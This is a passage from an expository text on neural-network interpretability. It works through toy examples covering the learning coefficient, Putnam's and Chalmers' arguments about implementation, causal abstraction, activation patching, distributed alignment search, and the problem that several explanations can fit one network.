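Here x(c) is the state that checkpoint c produces for a given token. All the checkpoints share the latents f, but each has its own encoder and decoder matrices. The length of a latent's column in W_dec(c) shows how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint, and the column's direction is the feature's direction in state space. If a latent's column is (0, 0) at the first checkpoint, (1, 0) at the second and (0.6, 0.8) at the third, the feature appeared between the first two and then turned by 53°.

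According to Barez and colleagues, studies that follow features through training have found that they form in roughly the same order. Features for particular tokens and other surface properties form first, and more abstract ones, including some that apply across languages, form later. A feature's direction keeps changing after its meaning has become clear, and eventually settles.

A crosscoder shares the weaknesses of other sparse dictionaries, such as splitting and absorption. Because its latents are shared by design, it may also represent two different features as one if they are active on the same tokens. It can show when a feature appears, but explaining why it appeared requires changing something about the training and seeing whether the feature still forms.

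### The shape of the loss

*Singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a measure that researchers can use without knowing what they are looking for, unlike the methods described so far. Many different weights can give a network the same behaviour, and the measure reflects the size of the region around the present weights where the loss is not noticeably worse.

Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. When ε is small, V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*. In the two-weight network with a target of 3, every pair of weights a and b whose product is 3 has zero loss. The nearby weights with a loss below ε form a strip along this curve. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. If the task instead fixed a and b separately, the region would be a small disc with an area proportional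 to ε, and λ would be 1. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the strip's area 10-fold but the disc's 100-fold. A higher coefficient means that the loss constrains the weights more tightly, which is interpreted in the theory as a more complex solution.

For real networks, researchers estimate the coefficient by randomly sampling nearby weights. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues found that in transformers, changes in the coefficient during training coincide with recognisable stages of development. George Wang and colleagues then estimated it separately for each attention head in a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. The coefficient followed similar curves over training in heads with similar roles. Heads with low values tended to carry out simple algorithms, such as induction or matching brackets, while heads with high values tended to memorise common sequences of tokens. The team also used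 the curves to find a previously undescribed circuit for such sequences, including ones with gaps.

The coefficient is useful for finding when and where something is changing, but it does not show what a head computes. Wang's group still had to examine the heads to learn that. Estimating the coefficient for single heads takes a lot of computation, and so far researchers have done so only in very small models. Barez and colleagues also note that the evidence is largely retrospective. Researchers have matched changes in the coefficient to known events after training, but nobody has yet used it to predict an event.

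### Is there a mechanics of learning?

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect results such as the two-weight equation to develop into a general theory of training, which they call *learning mechanics*. They think it can ignore most details and predict aggregate quantities, just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

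Developers used to search for a new learning rate whenever they made a model wider. Theorists who studied infinitely wide networks then worked out how the initial weights and learning rates should change with width so that a network keeps learning features. Developers can now find a good learning rate on a small model and use almost the same rate, suitably scaled, on a much wider model.

A law about averages may hold for every network trained in a certain way and still leave open how any one of them works. In modular addition, for example, you could not tell from a smooth curve of average loss whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, or which five frequencies it uses. Van der Wal and colleagues trained language models from different random seeds and found that abilities mostly appeared at similar stages, although a few runs differed substantially. Such regularities help to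 predict when an ability will appear, but not which heads will carry it out.

Simon and colleagues largely accept this limit. They write that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and they compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They think it could help establish when common assumptions hold, such as that features are directions, and explain why mechanisms form, much as evolution explains why organisms have the organs they do. Such an explanation concerns what many networks share, like the single equation that covers neurons with very different ion channels.

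The objection holds for averages, but a theory of training can also make predictions about individual units. Given a unit's initial weights, the equation for competing frequencies predicts which frequency that unit will end up with. Developers can save a language model's initial weights too, but they can't calculate what those weights will lead to, because the parts of a large model do not grow independently as the frequencies do. At present, the only reliable way to find out what the initial weights and the data will produce is to run the training, and someone still has to examine the resulting network.

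Nanda and colleagues found the circles in a network trained on modular addition three years before Wang and colleagues derived them from the training examples. For XOR, Wang and colleagues used their theory to identify which frequencies to look for before anyone had trained the network.

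## When an algorithm's states belong to a network

According to several of the explanations so far, a network carries out a particular algorithm. For example, the review networks keep a running total, and some networks trained on modular addition add angles on a circle. For such an explanation to be true, each step of the algorithm must correspond to something in the network's activity. Correct answers alone cannot establish this, since Clock and Pizza networks solve the same task in different ways. The correspondence also needs restrictions, because if any pairing of activation states with steps is allowed, people can find one for almost any network and any algorithm.

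### Putnam's rock

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system carries out every finite automaton. A *finite automaton* is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument before criticising it:

1. A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly.
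2. Divide seven minutes into seven intervals, and call the rock's states during them s₁ to s₇.
3. Take an automaton that alternates between A and B, and so goes through the sequence ABABABA.
4. Let a mean "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇", and let b mean "s₂, s₄ or s₆".
5. The rock then alternates between a and b, so it carries out the automaton.

The same trick works on the two-unit network. It starts at (1, 0) and moves to (0.75, 0.25), (0.625, 0.375) and then (0.5625, 0.4375). If we label the first and third of these four states A and the second and fourth B, the network "alternates" between A and B, although it only moves steadily closer to (0.5, 0.5).

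Chalmers replies that the labels cover only what happened on one occasion. To implement the automaton, a system must go to a B state *whenever* it is in an A state, however it got there, and must also make the right transitions from states that didn't occur on that occasion. The labels above fail this test because a network that starts at (0, 1) passes through states that have no label.

However, Chalmers shows that some very simple systems still pass. Suppose a system has a clock, which reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial, which stays where it is set. The clock's states can stand for the successive steps of a run, and the dial's other settings can stand for runs that did not happen. Such a system carries out every automaton that takes no inputs. Automata with inputs are harder to match, but a system can carry one out if it produces the right outputs, has a dial and records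 all its inputs. For example, imagine an automaton that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 whatever the result. A device that has a dial, records its inputs and always outputs 0 would count as carrying out the whole test.

### States made of parts

Chalmers traces the problem to the automaton's states, which have no internal structure. He therefore proposes the *combinatorial-state automaton*, whose state is a list of substates [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. Each substate has its own update rule, which may depend on the whole list and on the inputs. A system implements the automaton only if it has a separate part for each substate and makes the right transition from every combination of substates, including combinations that never occur.

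This condition is much harder to satisfy by relabelling. Ten substates of two values each have 1,024 combinations, and each combination must lead to ten correct new values. Changing the label on one part's state affects every combination containing that state. A system can still satisfy the condition by relabelling if each part records the previous states of all the parts, but the system then grows at every step. With three parts, it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers thinks a good definition should exclude even this impossible system, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

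Others remain unconvinced. Curtis Brown argues that finite combinatorial-state automata without inputs still have trivial implementations, and that the format does not represent algorithms clearly, since such an automaton can do any computation in one step. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton's run. We can accept this without much harm to the explanation of networks, because we cannot infer from a matching sequence for one run what the network would do with another input.

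Distributed activity is a bigger problem for Chalmers's account, because he requires each substate to have its own physical region. Some such condition is needed, since otherwise a "part" could be any arbitrary labelling of the whole system's states, and the added structure would disappear. But the total s and the difference d in the two-unit network each involve both units. Under Chalmers's condition, the network therefore does not carry out the algorithm "keep the total and halve the difference", even though s and d follow exactly those rules.

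The condition should ensure independence, and s and d are independent. Every pair of values for s and d corresponds to a state of the two units, with h₁ = (s + d)/2 and h₂ = (s − d)/2. Raising both units by 1 raises s by 2 and leaves d unchanged. Chalmers doubted that separate regions were necessary. Computers with virtual memory, for instance, store a program's variables wherever there is free space. He thought a weaker kind of independence might be enough but did not work one out.

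### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* offers a test that does not depend on where the parts are. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, and Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, apply it to Putnam's problem. They treat both the network L and the algorithm H as causal models, in which each variable has a function that computes it from other variables. Let τ translate the network's states into the algorithm's states, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The two models match if

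τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every permitted intervention i. On the left, someone intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, someone makes the corresponding change to the algorithm and runs that. The equation resembles the test for a closed update rule, but it also covers states that someone has set by hand.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation does not specify where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A *constructive* abstraction locates each variable by giving it its own group of units, with no overlap between groups. Geiger et al. describe a hand-built network that compares two pairs of inputs. Two of its hidden units hold max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero exactly when x₁ = x₂, so together they hold the variable "the first pair matches". Neither holds it alone, because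 the first is also zero when x₁ < x₂ and the second is also zero when x₁ > x₂.

Trained networks rarely divide up this neatly, so Geiger and his co-authors count a network as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after an *admissible* change of coordinates. Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on which changes are admissible. Suppose one element of a circuit, D₁, computes whether the first pair of inputs matches, and another, D₂, computes from all four inputs whether both comparisons give the same answer. No element represents whether the second pair matches, but a new variable for whether D₁ and D₂ are equal would give this value. The circuit seems to compare each pair separately when described using D₁ and this variable. But changing the first comparison without affecting the second would require both fixing D₁ and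 replacing the function that computes D₂, so it is at least doubtful that the circuit carries out two separate comparisons.

### Swapping part of a state

In practice, researchers test a proposed match with *interchange interventions*, also known as activation patching:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and save part of its activation state.
2. Run it on another input, the base, and replace the same part with the saved values.
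3. Let the rest of the computation continue.
4. Swap the corresponding variable in the algorithm, and compare the outputs.

The proportion of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

Suppose we think the linear two-unit network carries out a one-variable algorithm that keeps a total, adds every input to it, and reports it. The base run has reached (1, 0), with a total of 1, and the source run has reached (1, 2), with a total of 3. In the algorithm, replacing the base run's total with the source run's changes it from 1 to 3. In the network, we could copy any of several things.

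| Copied from the source | New state | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 2) | 3 |
| Component along (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 |

Copying unit 1 has no effect and copying unit 2 transfers the whole total, because unit 1 happens to have the same value in both runs. Both units contribute equally to the total, so this result doesn't show that unit 2 stores it. If the source were (3, 0), copying unit 1 would transfer everything and copying unit 2 nothing. If it were (2, 1), each would transfer half of the change.

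For the last row, we split each state into a part along (1, 1) and a part along (1, −1). The base is (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5), and the source is (1.5, 1.5) + (−0.5, 0.5). Adding the source's first part to the base's second part gives (1.5, 1.5) + (0.5, −0.5) = (2, 1), which has the source's total and the base's difference between units.

This swap transfers the sum by design, so the new state would have a sum of 3 in any network with two units. That number alone is no evidence for the algorithm, and the evidence comes from what the network does next. If the next input is (0, −1.5), the algorithm gives 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. The linear network goes from (2, 1) to (1.75, −0.25), which also has a sum of 1.5. With a rectifier, the network goes to (1.75, 0) instead, which has a sum of 1.75, so the algorithm does not describe that network correctly.

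### Searching for the right axes

We knew in advance that the total lies along (1, 1). *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search*, which looks for such directions automatically. The researcher first proposes an algorithm. The method then rotates the network's state, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two runs, rotates the state back and lets the network finish. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation so that the outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the remaining coordinates can hold activity that plays no part in the algorithm.

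Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that has to output "true" only if both of its inputs, p and q, are 1:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output means "true". The hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20°, since 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of that angle. Let the base be p = 0, q = 1, and let the source be p = 1, q = 1. Replacing the base's p with the source's makes both of the algorithm's inputs 1, so the answer should become "true". Copying h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false". If we first rotate the hidden state back by 20°, its coordinates are p and q. Swapping the first coordinate then produces the source's hidden state, and the output is 0.08, or "true". The network does implement the algorithm, but p and q lie along directions rotated from the axes of its units.

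The researchers then applied the method to trained networks. One network judged whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The method found directions for the two comparisons with 100% accuracy. It also reached 100% on a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, where the proposed variable was whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the perfect score did not establish what this second variable was, because closer inspection showed that it could be split into the identities of the two words. The model was carrying both words forward, and the part of its state that the researchers had swapped did not contain a judgement about how the words were related. The comparisons in the first network could not be split in this way.

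### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A rotation can find only variables that lie along straight directions, and some quantities do not, such as the character count that Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps on a twisting curve. One could therefore allow the search to use curved coordinates as well. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on the coordinates, the test becomes empty. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five assumptions:

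- It must be possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with texts.
- Different inputs lead to different states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order of layers, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Since every input has its own hidden state, a sufficiently complicated map can give every input its own private values for all the new coordinates. Swapping values between two inputs then creates a combination that no single input produces. The map has to turn this combination back into some hidden state, and the network's ordinary runs don't limit which one. The map can therefore send the combination to a state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map then contains the algorithm's answers, much as Putnam's labels contained the sequence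 ABABABA.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained some of these maps, because a proof that such a map exists does not guarantee that anyone can find it. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations did much worse at the third layer of a small network than at earlier layers, which would normally suggest that the two comparisons are no longer present at the third layer. This difference vanished with nonlinear maps. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights.

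They also used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. In a typical text, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the pair. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, and also matched it to the two smallest models, which never learn the task. For the largest model, an eight-layer map reached nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model started to learn the task only around step 3,000.

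These experiments go beyond the theorem, which requires the network to solve the task. They are more worrying in practice, because we cannot learn what training has produced from a test that random networks also pass. However, the maps had low accuracy on texts with names that had not appeared in their training. A map that captured a real variable for the order of the names should work for any names, so testing on new kinds of input is a useful safeguard.

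Another option is to allow only rotations, whose accuracy followed the largest model's own performance much more closely. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend this where there is good reason to think the variable lies along a straight direction. Otherwise, they see no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers faced the same problem in older work on *probes*, small models trained to read a property from a network's state. They developed several partial remedies, such as measuring how much a probe can memorise, but did not agree on a solution.

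### Spurious variables along straight lines

Limiting the search to linear maps does not entirely remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra unit that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. A direction in the layer's other units determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

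Let g be the value of the extra unit, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let n be the position along the other direction, where the verb is plural if n is above zero. Both words are singular, so n is −1 for both. We can also describe the state by g and m = n − g. For "man", m is 0. If we replace g with its value for "woman" and keep m fixed, then n = m + g = 0 + 1 = 1, and the verb becomes plural. Gender appears to control the verb only because our coordinates tie n to g. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*, which connects a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output.

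The paper proves that linear maps can produce such features if the inputs are separated clearly enough, and that rotations can too under stricter conditions. Its experiments used rotations followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, this was enough to make the subject's gender appear to control the verb's number.

Nobody would propose that algorithm for English, but researchers had taken the paper's other example seriously. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for the carry, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find this variable, but searches using the slightly more flexible maps found one that worked well.

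Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested the two-dimensional space they had found by moving Llama's state to many points in it. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by ten along the other. For comparison, they mapped the direction that a Pythia model uses for subject-verb agreement. There, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. Deleting the two dimensions from Llama's state lowered its accuracy on additions from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Llama may still compute a carry somewhere, but they probably did not find it with this map.

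### Several algorithms in one network

Even a genuine match may not be the only one. An example is a tiny network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. Its two hidden units are u = a + b and v = max(0, a + b − 0.5), and its output is 3u − 4v, which counts as 1 if it is above 0.5.

| Inputs | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
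| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

We can read u and v in two ways that both fit all four inputs. In the first, u means "at least one input is 1" and v means "both inputs are 1", so the output is 1 when u is true and v is false. In the second, we count u as true only when its value is 2, and v as true when its value is 0.5 or 1.5. Then u means "both inputs are 1" and v means "at least one input is 1", so the output is 1 when v is true and u is false.

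An interchange intervention can distinguish the two readings. In a base with one active input, v = 0.5. Copying u = 0 from a source where both inputs are 0 makes the output 0 − 2 = −2, which counts as 0. Under the first reading, this changes u from true to false, so the answer should be 0. Under the second, u was already false, so the answer should still be 1. The result rules out the second reading, while the first also gives the right answer for every other swap of u and v.

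Interventions do not always leave a single candidate. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check nearly every possible explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions of two inputs. For one XOR network with two hidden layers of three units, they searched in two ways:

- They looked for *circuits*, subsets of the units and connections that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each.
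- They proposed two algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched each algorithm's variables under every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, and both algorithms had some.

Méloux and colleagues compared different explanations of one network with fixed weights, whereas the studies of recurrent networks had compared different networks that solve one task. They chose explanations with the same aim and the same kind of simplification, so the disagreement does not come from describing the network at different levels of detail. They count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

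Increasing the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network to compute more functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions, perhaps because it left fewer spare units. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers.

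The totals probably exaggerate how much the explanations differ, because two circuits count separately even if they differ by a single connection. Removing everything outside a circuit also tests only whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, so if a network has two copies of the same mechanism, each copy passes. But the 159 perfect matches are harder to dismiss, since they come from a much stricter test. It is an open question whether large language models have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects it to disappear in larger models should show why.

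They found that preferring the simplest circuit would still leave more than one candidate. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal justification for leaving any part out. Another option is to judge explanations by several kinds of evidence. People who want only to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But two algorithms that give the same results on every test so far could still predict different results for an untried intervention, and then it would matter which is right.

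### What an intervention can establish

Hu and colleagues propose principles for inferring mechanisms from experiments like these. They distinguish several conclusions that are easy to confuse, and ask researchers to say which one their evidence supports.

A network can contain information that it does not use. If a later layer reads only the sum of the units in the two-unit network, we can still work out their difference from the state, but changing the difference while holding the sum fixed never changes what that layer receives. Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models that encode grammatical properties their task does not require, and in which how easily a property can be read is a poor guide to its importance. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that part of a system represents something only if the information is present, the system uses it, and the part can misrepresent it. For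 example, a variable for "these two match" might be on when the two differ, causing the network to give the wrong answer.

A successful intervention shows that a part is causally relevant, but usually leaves several possibilities for its role. Adding 1 to unit 2 at (1, 0) raises the sum by 1, so unit 2 matters. Unit 2 could be a separate memory for its own input, or it could share one total with unit 1, and the sum would be the same either way. We can tell which by looking at unit 1 a step later. If unit 2 were a separate memory, the intervention would leave unit 1 at 0.75, but unit 1 rises to 1 because the units share what they store. Hu and colleagues recommend this kind of test, in which researchers state what a part is supposed to do and then work out which other quantities should change, when, and which should stay the same.

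The result also depends on how researchers intervene. Setting unit 2 to zero at (1, 0) changes nothing because it is already zero, but setting it to its average over many runs might have a large effect. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the results of activation patching in language models similarly depend on how researchers corrupt the input and measure the outcome.

Removing a part can also mislead, since later components may compensate for it. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the score of the correct answer, and a later head adds whatever is missing from 3. Removing either head leaves the score at 3, and removing both lowers it to 0. Hu and colleagues report that the amount of compensation in real language models varies from one input to another. The test on Llama's additions is strong evidence rather than proof, because other components might have compensated for the two missing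 dimensions.

Removing parts in combination can show how they depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in a motor area on both sides of the brain indicated which movement was coming. Each side might keep the plan by itself, the two might hold it redundantly, or each might need the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Either side could therefore keep the plan on its own and use it to restore the other.
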